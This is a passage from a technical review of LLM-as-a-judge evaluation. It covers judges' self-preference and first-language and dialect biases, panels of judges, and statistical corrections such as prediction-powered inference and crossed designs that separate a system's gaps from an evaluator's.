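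$$R = \frac{\text{share of the judge's own failures that it marks as passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it marks as passes}}$$

A lenient judge doesn't get a high ratio just for being lenient, because leniency raises both shares. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On code, most judges had a ratio significantly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8 and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5's ratio is less dramatic than it looks, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly and a ratio of two small error rates can easily become very large. On simple writing instructions, nearly all the judges had ratios above 1, but only two had ratios significantly above 1.

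The health conversations in HealthBench provide the result closest to Roytburg and colleagues' control. On criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was 1.46 times as likely to pass its own answer as Claude's. It gave itself a bonus of about 4.6 points out of 100 relative to how it scored other models, enough to change a close ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear self-preference on HealthBench, and the two Llama 4 judges had ratios below 1. Since HealthBench has no objective answers, the reference was a majority vote of five models, one of them from the GPT family. Removing that model from the vote raised GPT-5's overall ratio from 1.54 to about 1.67.

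The two studies can be reconciled. Roytburg and colleagues show that the usual measurement greatly exaggerates self-preference, while Pombal and colleagues show that some judges still have a good deal of it after controls for difficulty. Pombal and colleagues also found that it was much weaker in rubric scoring than in pairwise comparison, where the judge compares its own answer directly with another. Within a rubric, self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe faults and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals.

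Results on other recent models are just as mixed. *PRIMEAPE* compared judges with human labels, subtracted the same difference for unrelated control judges, and found that Claude Sonnet 4 still favoured the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 points. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found no overall self-preference in GPT-5.4 when it judged whether models had used software tools correctly, and *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern among its three judges. Self-preference seems to depend on the combination of judge and task, so a team can't assume that a result for one combination applies to others.

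The safest choice is a judge from a different family than the model being tested. A different model from the same developer may not be enough, because in the code test GPT-5 was also about 12 times as likely to excuse failures by GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, as failures by unrelated models.

### First language and essay scores

When a judge scores people's writing, its sensitivity to style can lead to discrimination. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a judge on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test used in university admissions. Native speakers of 11 languages wrote 1,100 essays per language, and human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. The judge was Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that Gayed had trained further on 480 other essays. It put 77.8% of the essays in the same band as the human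 raters.

That overall figure hides a consistent difference between language groups. Within each band, essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored higher on average than essays by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The gap was 0.21 points among low-rated essays, 0.33 among medium-rated ones and 0.30 among high-rated ones, on a scale with a maximum of 5. The 11 languages also ranked in nearly the same order in every band.

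The offset makes the judge's apparent accuracy depend on the band. Among essays that humans rated low, the judge agreed with them on 66% of the East Asian group's essays but 48% of the European group's, because it placed many of the European group's essays in a higher band. Among high-rated essays, it agreed on 86% by German speakers and 52% by Japanese speakers. An evaluator who looked only at overall agreement would find 76.5% for German speakers and 79.1% for Japanese speakers, and might conclude that the judge worked slightly better for Japanese speakers.

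The number of training essays from each language doesn't explain the offset. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of them (56 and 52), but Korean speakers scored below the average for their band and Spanish speakers scored above it.

But Gayed cannot tell whether the offset is bias, because each band covers a range of quality. Human raters put 43% of the European group's essays in the high band and 22% of the East Asian group's, so the European essays within a band may have been better. As a rough estimate, if each group's true scores follow a bell curve that matches its share of essays in each band, differences in quality would produce a gap of about 0.02 points in the low band, 0.1 in the medium band and 0.2 in the high band. Errors in the human ratings could widen each gap by up to about 0.1 points. Real differences in quality could therefore explain most of the offset in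 the high band, but probably not all of it in the other two.

Settling the question would require either the original human scores, which the public data don't include, or a second human rating of some of the essays. If the offset is bias, its consistency makes it a good candidate for statistical correction.

### Writing style as a penalty

An experiment can avoid this uncertainty by keeping the content fixed. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They had two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, score every version from 1 to 10, and instructed both not to penalise grammar, style, informal language or non-standard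 English.

Both models did so anyway in the essays. The table shows the average points lost, with the effect size (Cohen's *d*) in brackets.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 (4.25) | 1.20 (2.29) |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 (2.30) | 0.90 (2.92) |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 (1.19) | 0.30 (0.64) |

Cohen's *d* expresses the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. The values here are very large partly because the penalties were so consistent. Qwen took fewer points off for non-native phrasing than Llama did, but its effect size is larger because its penalty varied less from essay to essay. The number of points lost matters more than the effect size to someone whose grade is at stake.

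In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 comparisons was statistically significant. Qwen deducted 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics (*p* = 0.017). Neither this penalty nor Qwen's penalty for grammar errors in essays would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 18 comparisons. The mathematics results offer little reassurance that the models are unbiased, because both gave nearly every answer close to full marks and their scores had almost no correlation with the human ones, which left little room for a bias to show.

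The sample is small, and the researchers wrote the "non-native" versions themselves, so the phrasing may not match how real learners write. An informal rewrite can also weaken an argument without changing its facts. Still, the experiment strengthens the case that the TOEFL scores are biased, since it shows that judges can mark down non-native phrasing when the content is meant to be the same. A team could combine the two designs by correcting only the language of real essays and scoring both versions.

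### Automated searches for unknown biases

Swap tests only find biases that somebody has thought of. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model, the "teacher", to look for others. The search starts from seven known biases and a set of answer pairs in which one answer is better.

1. The teacher rewrites the worse answer in each pair to include one of the known biases, for example by making it longer.
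2. The judge picks an answer and explains its choice. The program keeps the cases it gets wrong and asks it to explain its reasoning further.
3. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases they suggest and merges duplicates.
4. To check each candidate, the teacher rewrites the worse answers in a separate test set to include it. If the judge then makes more mistakes than before, the candidate joins the list and the search starts again.

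The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models. These included favouring new or unusual information and favouring answers that match the source text word for word. On average, the rewritten answers raised the judges' error rate by 6.9 percentage points.

Some of these biases may be ones already known, such as a bias toward longer answers. The rewritten answers were longer than the originals, so the researchers repeated part of the test with the answers shortened to about their original length. Rewriting had raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but with the shortened answers it was only 27.9%. Lai and colleagues take the remaining increase as evidence that length isn't the main cause. But shortening the answers removed most of the increase, either because length had caused it or because the biased passages were cut too. The rule for accepting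 a candidate bias is also lenient. Any rise in errors counts, however small, so a search that tries many candidates will accept some by chance.

Lai and colleagues also used the method to build JudgeBench-Pro, a set of 1,178 difficult pairs. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of them and Doubao-Seed-1.6, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, in 20.4%. The researchers kept only pairs that another model had got wrong in both orders, so these figures don't describe ordinary use, but they show that biases found in a small model can mislead a much larger one. Such a search is probably best used to suggest possible biases, each of which the team then checks with its own swap test on new items.

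### How well the remedies work

**Order swapping** means running each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, which doubles the number of calls to the judge. When Pombal and colleagues do this, they keep the winner if one run gives a winner and the other a tie, and they record a tie if the runs name different winners. This prevents a preference for the first or second position from deciding the outcome, but it has no effect on other biases. If many ties come from contradictory verdicts, that is a sign that the judge can't tell the answers apart.

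**Mixed panels** help less than their size suggests because judges tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another and similar questions. The panel was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 votes, which by this formula means a correlation of about 0.33 to 0.44. At a correlation of 0.4, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.5 votes. On one dataset the panel was right 77.7% of the time, while its best member, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 84.2% of the time on its own.

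Choosing judges from different model families doesn't reliably make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that it made no consistent difference across two datasets, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that errors stayed correlated when judges from different families shared a prompt. The shared prompt may be part of the problem. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that bias fell more when panel members also differed in settings such as prompt design and rating scale.

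Panels are more useful against self-preference, which differs from judge to judge. In Pombal and colleagues' code test, a majority vote of judges from five families cut the ratio for GPT-5's answers from 20 to about 4. But *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four families it tested favoured their own family, so a panel with two GPT models and one Claude model would favour GPT. A team can balance the families or leave out any family whose systems it is testing.

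A small panel of judges with opposite biases could do better than a larger one. In a simulation, *BayesJudge* (2026) combined one judge that favoured the first answer with one that favoured the second. The pair's error was 0.082, and adding a third, unbiased judge raised it slightly to 0.089. However, one of the biased judges had an error of only 0.078 when used alone, and the other had 0.161, so the pair mainly protected against picking the worse judge.

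**Reasoning before scoring** seems to reduce some biases but not others. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured how far the wording and order of the options pushed models towards "yes" or "no" on moral questions. Claude Opus 5's combined bias on the study's scale fell from 0.32 with reasoning turned off to 0.04 with maximum reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no such improvement with a low level of reasoning.

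The evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduces self-preference is poor. Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced self-preference in some models and increased it in others, notably the Qwen models. When Pombal and colleagues compared levels of reasoning on simple writing instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at the default setting to 92% at the highest. Its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63, though the ranges of uncertainty overlap. A team that turns on reasoning to improve accuracy should therefore repeat its swap tests.

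## Correcting scores for the judge's known errors

Order swaps, panels and extra reasoning remove only part of a judge's bias. If the remaining bias is consistent, a team can measure it and subtract it from the average score. This requires a calibration set, a sample of items that both the judge and trusted human raters have scored.

### From the raw pass rate to the true one

Suppose a judge marks each of the hospital chatbot's replies as good or bad. Its sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of truly good replies that it accepts, and its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of truly bad replies that it rejects. If a share θ of the replies is good, the judge passes *q*₁ of those and also lets through 1 − *q*₀ of the bad ones. The raw pass rate is therefore

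$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for θ gives the corrected accuracy:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges. Its standard example is a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If half the replies are good, the judge correctly passes 0.45 of all replies and wrongly passes 0.15, for a pass rate of 0.60. The formula corrects this to (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.5, the true share of good replies.

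This judge overstates any true accuracy below 0.75 and understates any above it, which shrinks real gaps in accuracy. If two groups have true accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7, their raw rates are 0.84 and 0.72, so a 20-point gap appears as 12 points, even though the judge has the same error rates for both groups. The true gap is multiplied by the formula's denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which statisticians call Youden's *J*. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad replies equally often.

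The correction applies only to averages. It estimates what share of the replies is good, but doesn't identify which ones.

### Judges that make different errors for different groups

In the next example, the chatbot serves two groups equally well, but the judge wrongly rejects more of group B's good replies.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.80 | 0.80 | |
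| Judge's sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.85 | |
| Raw pass rate | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Corrected with each group's own sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Corrected with a pooled sensitivity of 0.90 | 0.857 | 0.743 | 0.114 |

Correcting each group with its own error rates removes the false gap, but the pooled correction widens it. The pooled correction subtracts the same amount from both raw rates and divides both by the same *J*, here 0.7, so the gap becomes 0.08 / 0.7, or about 0.11. Because *J* is less than 1 for any imperfect judge, correcting both groups with the same error rates always enlarges the raw gap. That adjustment is right only if the judge's error rates are the same for both groups.

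You can't tell which case applies from an overall accuracy figure. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) asked six language models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and varied how hard the prompts pushed for an answer. An automatic scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims. On a balanced sample of 288 answers, the scorer's F1 score, a common accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.916, but its false-positive rate was 2.6% for one type of prompt and 33.3% for another. With only 48 answers per type, chance may explain some of that difference.

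Crayton then compared the scorer with a reference rater on 300 matched cases. A prompt that expressed certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims over a neutral prompt by 9.3 percentage points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference rater, a difference that could easily be chance. Crayton compared prompts, but the same algebra applies to groups of people, so a team should report the judge's errors separately for each group it compares.

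### How many human labels a correction needs

The judge's error rates are themselves estimates, and the confidence interval has to reflect that. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected accuracy as

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of replies that only the judge scores, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of bad and good replies in the calibration set. Running the judge on more replies shrinks only the first term. A low *J* makes all three terms larger.

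In one of their examples, about 200 labels bring the length of the 95% interval below 0.1. This case is unusually easy because the corrected accuracy is zero. The raw pass rate is 0.3, which a judge with a specificity of 0.7 would produce even if every reply were bad. Accuracy can't be negative, so the half of the interval below zero is cut off. If the true accuracy is 0.5, the same formula gives an interval about 0.18 long with 200 labels, and shortening it to 0.1 takes about 640 labels.

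Comparing groups requires more labels, because each group needs its own calibration set and the uncertainties add up. Crayton corrected the scores for two prompts separately, using 48 labels for each. The correction reduced the difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, but the interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7, too wide to be useful.

Sometimes it's better to ignore the judge and average the human labels. Lee and colleagues compared the two options for a fixed number of labels and unlimited judge scores. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected judge estimate can have lower variance than the human average only if both exceed about 85%. At 90%, it has lower variance when the true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, was accurate enough, including Claude Opus 4.6.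 The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method usually gets more out of the same labels. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average over all the replies and subtracts the judge's average error in the calibration set:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \bar{\hat Y}_{\text{all}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

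*Ŷ* is the judge's score, *Y* is the human score, and *m* is the number of replies with both. If the judge averages 3.9 out of 5 overall and scores the calibration replies 0.3 points higher than the humans do, the corrected average is 3.6. The sensitivity formula can also handle rating scales, but a six-level scale requires estimating 30 separate error probabilities.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the average human score and adds an adjustment based on the judge:

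$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar{Y}_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat Y}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{\hat Y}_{\text{cal}}\right)$$

The weight λ depends on how well the judge's scores track the human ones. For a useless judge it is close to zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a lower variance than the sensitivity formula in large samples when the team picks the calibration items at random. They also prove that for yes/no scores, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any such method can be.

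Applied to the two groups in the table above, with 200 randomly chosen human labels per group and unlimited judge scores, the published variance formulas give these margins:

| Method | 95% margin of error on the gap |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity, separately for each group | ±9.2 points |
| Human labels only | ±7.8 points |
| PPI | ±6.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.8 points |

The judge's false gap was 8 points. Even with 400 human labels in total, the sensitivity formula typically couldn't rule out a gap of that size.

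Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels a judge is worth. If humans label *N*_lab of *N* items and the judge's scores have a squared correlation of ρ² with theirs, the effective number of labels is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\left(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N\right)}$$

With 50 human labels, 1,000 items and a ρ² of 0.4, the result is about 81. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, with 15 as an absolute minimum. These numbers are meant to ensure that the method works properly, but the interval may still be wide.

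In Arawjo's simulations, scores needed correcting even when the judge agreed well with humans, a case in which many teams skip the correction. On rating scales, the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". The likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little noise, so a small bias easily becomes statistically significant.

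Bias can also hide an improvement. Arawjo simulated a feedback tool whose new instructions made its writing shorter and better by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge favored long answers and scored the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one, even though the judge's agreement with human scores was 0.83. After a correction based on 15 human-scored items per version, the new version scored 1.43 points higher, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

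### Choosing the calibration items

PPI depends on random sampling, but teams tend to have humans label the replies that look doubtful. Crayton's scorer had an F1 score of 0.669 on 550 answers chosen largely for their difficulty, compared with 0.916 on the balanced sample. A difficult sample is good for finding failures, but its error rates don't apply to ordinary replies. The team also has to develop the judge's prompt on items outside the calibration set, because if it adjusts the prompt until the judge matches the calibration labels, the judge will look more accurate than it is.

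An old calibration set can bias a PPI estimate even if the judge hasn't changed. Suppose three-quarters of the replies in the set were good, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It passes 75% of them, so its average error is zero. The team later tests a weaker chatbot that gives good replies half the time. The judge passes 60%, PPI makes no correction, and the estimate is 10 points too high. The sensitivity formula still gives 50%, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it for calibration sets that a team reuses.

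But the formula is correct only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a reply's length or style may change them. They suggest estimating error rates separately for, say, short and long replies, correcting each group's scores and then combining the results, but leave this for future work. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise warns that a single correction can fail on new data if error rates vary with features of the case. Most versions of PPI also require a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings where earlier votes influence which models people compare next.

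### Borrowing another system's calibration

Labels are expensive, so evaluators may want to measure the judge's error rates on one system and apply them to the next. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* with two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The same correction was applied to both models, and all its calibration labels came from Qwen's answers.

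In biology, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared correction | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, calibrated separately for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. It also accepted 65% of Gemma's wrong answers, so its *J* was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The gap between the models' raw scores already had the wrong sign. The shared correction divided that gap by a positive *J*, which kept the sign and made the error much larger, yet the result still looked statistically reliable. Correcting each model separately gave estimates too imprecise to use. PPI++ got the sign right, but its interval didn't contain the true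 value.

Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. A large difference rules out using a shared correction, but a small one doesn't make a shared correction safe. In mathematics, the two models were nearly tied (Gemma led by 0.3 points) and the difference in *J* wasn't statistically significant, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

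A hospital would run the same risk if it had human labels only for patients with proficient health literacy and used them to correct the scores for everyone. If it can't afford labels for both groups, it should report the comparison as unresolved.

### Correcting many groups at once

Correcting each bias separately becomes impractical if a judge has overlapping biases related to answer order, length and source. Multicalibration handles many groups of comparisons together. It starts from the judge's stated confidence that a human would prefer the first of two answers, and requires that confidence to be approximately calibrated within every group on a list and at every level of confidence. For example, when the judge states 70% confidence, humans should prefer the first answer about 70% of the time in each group.

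*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents CaLLM, a way to do this without having the list in advance. It converts the text of both answers into numbers. An algorithm then uses these numbers and the judge's confidence to search the human-labelled examples for kinds of comparison where the confidence is consistently too high or too low, and adjusts the confidence in those cases. Unlike the formulas above, this can change individual verdicts.

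The researchers tested it on five collections of human-labelled comparisons, with an open model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, as the judge. It reduced calibration error by a median of about 64% for answer order, 60% for length and 46% for model family, while the best competing results were about 36%, 22% and 31%. Naming the groups explicitly reduced the error further, by an average of about 32% for length. The judge's agreement with humans also rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

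The method needs a lot of labels. The remaining error for answer order was 2.8% on the largest collection, with 73,900 comparisons, but 13.4% on the smallest, with 709. The guarantees are weaker for rare groups, and groups missing from the calibration data may get no protection. The tests covered features of answers, not groups of people. A hospital could add patients' health literacy as a named group, but these results don't show how well that would work.

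### Correcting essay scores from a small marked sample

The simplest way to correct a judge's essay scores is to subtract the average difference between its scores and those of human markers. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) recommend this in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, after comparing five open models' scores with human scores on three collections of essays. On essays by English learners, Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar 1.04 points lower than humans did on a five-point scale, but cohesion only 0.12 points lower, so each criterion needs its own correction.

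Kucia and colleagues also calculated how many human-marked essays it takes to detect such an offset. For the English learners' essays, the median across models, criteria and prompts was five. In another collection, detecting an offset of only 0.05 points took up to 1,460 essays. They did not test whether subtracting the offset improves the scores of new essays.

Detecting an offset takes far fewer essays than measuring it precisely. If the differences between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, five essays give a margin of error of at least half a point, and reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 140 essays. Subtracting a constant leaves the spread of scores unchanged. Llama's grammar scores had a standard deviation of 0.54, compared with 0.69 for the human scores, so after the correction Llama would still tend to underrate the best essays and overrate the worst.

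A single offset for all writers would not correct the difference that Gayed found between European and East Asian writers of TOEFL essays, so a testing organisation would need to estimate a separate offset for each group. With the same standard deviation, measuring the difference between two offsets to within 0.1 points takes about 280 human-marked essays per group. Using these offsets to correct group averages is reasonable, but adding points to a student's grade because of their first language is much harder to defend, since the group's average offset may not fit that student.

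### Errors in the human labels

All these methods move the judge's scores towards the human labels, whether or not the humans are right. Suppose the chatbot's true accuracy is 0.80 for both groups, but the raters wrongly reject 5% of group B's good replies. Their pass rate for group B is then 0.76. A judge that made no errors would score both groups at 0.80, and the correction would create a false gap by lowering group B's score to 0.76.

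Lee and colleagues treat human evaluation as the truth, and *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* acknowledges that its method inherits the limitations of human preferences. If people prefer long answers for their length alone, a judge calibrated to their votes will favor them too. Crayton's two reference raters were language models. They agreed on about 95% of the labels but may share errors, so a scorer that matches them isn't necessarily right.

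A team should therefore have a different panel rescore some of the calibration items before correcting any scores. If the panels disagree more about one group's replies than another's, the corrected gap will depend on whose labels the team uses, so the team should report the result for each panel.

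## Telling whether a gap comes from the system or the evaluator

Correcting a judge's scores only aligns them with a human panel's, so any gap that remains may come from the system, the panel or both. A team can narrow down the source by changing one part of the evaluation at a time, starting with the test that takes the fewest resources.

### Same output, different identity cue

The first step is a swap test in which the reply stays the same and only the user's apparent group changes. If the scores differ consistently, the evaluator is reacting to the user's apparent group, and the system can't be causing the difference.

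In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) ran tests of this kind on 19 models. One experiment put names associated with different ethnic groups into the same short biographies. The other used 35 short texts, each written with the same content in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The models answered yes/no questions about the texts and the people in them.

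Names and dialect had opposite effects on whether the models rated a person hireable. The models rated people hireable 3.1 percentage points more often with names associated with Black people than with White names, but 30.5 points less often with AAVE than with standard English. They also labelled the AAVE messages toxic 9.1 points more often. An audit that changed only the names could have suggested that the models slightly favoured Black applicants, so a team should test dialect as well.

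A dialect swap is harder to build than a name swap because the rewrite has to sound natural and keep the meaning. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) had native speakers check its automatic rewrites by ranking versions of 100 sentences for fluency, coherence, understandability and overall quality. They preferred its converter to an earlier one 74% to 79% of the time. Those rankings show that the dialect was convincing, but a team also needs someone to confirm that both versions mean the same thing.

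Asking a judge whether the cue affected its score isn't reliable. Törnberg notes that models rarely acknowledge such influences when they justify their labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) proposes a stricter check. It attaches different sources, genders, ethnicities or education levels to identical responses and, when the verdict changes, checks whether the judge's reasoning mentions the cue.

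Even if the scores don't change, the evaluator may react to a feature of the replies, such as length, that differs between the groups in real use. The test also fixes what the evaluator reads, while a human reviewer often decides when to stop reading. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025) reports experiments in which differences between groups made evaluators misjudge people who were atypical of their group. Errors rose by about 3 percentage points when evaluators received a set amount of information and by 7 points when they chose how much to gather.

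### Same evaluator, different systems

The next step is to have the same evaluator score a second system on the same test items. As before, the measured gap for system *s*, *D_s*, is the true gap, *G_s*, plus the gap that the evaluator adds. The difference between two systems is therefore

$$D_1 - D_2 = G_1 - G_2$$

The evaluator's contribution cancels out, so the team can tell which system treats the groups more unequally without knowing anything about the evaluator's bias. The team still can't tell whether either system treats the groups equally.

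The same subtraction removes differences in raters' severity from ordinary comparisons. *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026) had three groups of chemists rate AI-planned and published routes for making complex molecules. Some groups rated both kinds of route more leniently than others did, so the researchers compared the routes within each rater or group, not by raw averages across raters.

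The most useful second "system" is a set of replies that people have written to be equally good for both groups. The true gap is then zero, so any gap the evaluator reports comes from the evaluator. If a judge shows a gap of 5 points on these replies and 12 on the chatbot's, about 7 points can be attributed to the chatbot. This estimate depends on the written replies really being equally good, which members of both groups should check. The written replies should also resemble the chatbot's in length and style, or the judge may not be equally biased on both sets.

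The subtraction fails if the evaluator's bias depends on the system, as when a judge favours replies from its own model family. If every system shows the same gap, the evaluator may be the cause, but the questions from one group may also be harder, or the systems may share a flaw because their developers trained them on similar data.

A company that updates its system while the same people keep scoring it gets a version of this test without extra work. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026. After a large update on 12 April, the agent's quality index rose by 0.20 standard deviations. On 23 April, the company that supplied the underlying model launched a new version, which the agent didn't use. The index moved by only 0.02, as expected if the scores reflected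 changes in the agent rather than news of the launch.

Each of these comparisons used only four batches of interviews, so Zhang and Esposito treat the results as rough estimates. The largest jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came in late May, when no update was logged. An unrecorded change, an unannounced update by the supplier or a different mix of candidates could have caused it. Holding the evaluator fixed has limited use when nobody knows exactly when the system changed.

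### Several evaluators and several systems

A team can study both sources together by having every evaluator score every system, which statisticians call a crossed design. In this invented example, a panel and a judge each score two chatbots. Each figure is group A's acceptance rate minus group B's, in percentage points.

| | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 10 | 4 |
| Judge | 14 | 8 |

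Both evaluators find a gap 6 points larger for chatbot 1 than for chatbot 2, so that difference comes from the chatbots. The judge reports a gap 4 points larger than the panel does for each chatbot, which is a difference between the evaluators. If the judge had instead reported gaps of 14 points for chatbot 1 and 4 for chatbot 2, it would have matched the panel on chatbot 2 and differed only on chatbot 1. The team would then look for something in chatbot 1's replies that the judge marks down or the panel overlooks.

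The design can't explain the 4 points that the panel reports for chatbot 2. If *B_j* is the gap that evaluator *j* adds, then for any number *c*

$$D_{sj} = G_s + B_j = (G_s + c) + (B_j - c)$$

The team can add 4 points to every system's gap and subtract 4 from every evaluator's without changing any number in the table. Adding more systems or evaluators doesn't determine *c*. For that, the team needs one system or evaluator whose own gap it already knows.

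Zhang and Esposito run into the same limit with their reviewers. Reviewer B joined in May and scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A on the batches they both scored. As B took over about half the work, the raw average stayed almost flat, rising 0.002 standard deviations a month. Adjusting for the reviewers showed that the agent had improved by 0.102 standard deviations a month. The shared batches show how far apart the reviewers are and how the agent changed, but not which reviewer is right about the agent's quality.

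One severity figure per reviewer wasn't enough, either. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on delays and only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure, but flagged fewer critical failures. If the agent had been slow mainly for candidates with poor connections, B would have reported a larger gap for them than A would have.

The adjustment also assumes that reviewers within a batch get interviews of similar difficulty and that their severity stays constant. But the difference between reviewers A and B varied from 0.53 to 0.90 across nine batches, more than chance would explain. Zhang and Esposito consider the adjustment good enough to estimate a trend over months, but not the level of a single batch. As a check, they looked only at reviewer A, who had scored every batch, and found an improvement of 0.124 a month.

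### How many evaluators a crossed design needs

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, splits the variation in scores into parts that belong to the systems, the items, the judges and their combinations. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied it to 350,000 scores. Nine judges scored 42 systems, each made from a model and a prompt, and they scored every answer three times. The error variance when comparing systems is

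$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sij}}{n_i n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_j n_r}$$

where *n_i*, *n_j* and *n_r* are the numbers of items, judges and runs. The term σ²_si covers systems that do better on some items than others, and σ²_sj covers judges that favour some systems over others. The term σ²_sij covers quirks of a particular system, item and judge together, and σ²_e is the variation between identical runs.

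With one judge, adding items shrinks every term except σ²_sj, so reliability has a ceiling. Reliability is the share of variance in the systems' scores that reflects real differences between systems, and researchers usually want at least 0.80. On MT-Bench, a common set of chatbot questions, Anand puts the ceiling at 0.60 across all nine judges and about 0.80 across the six current ones. When the judges compared pairs of answers instead of scoring each one, the ceiling rose to about 0.99, so the scoring format can matter more than the size of the panel.

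For a group gap, the corresponding term is a judge's different treatment of the two groups, which more replies won't reduce either.

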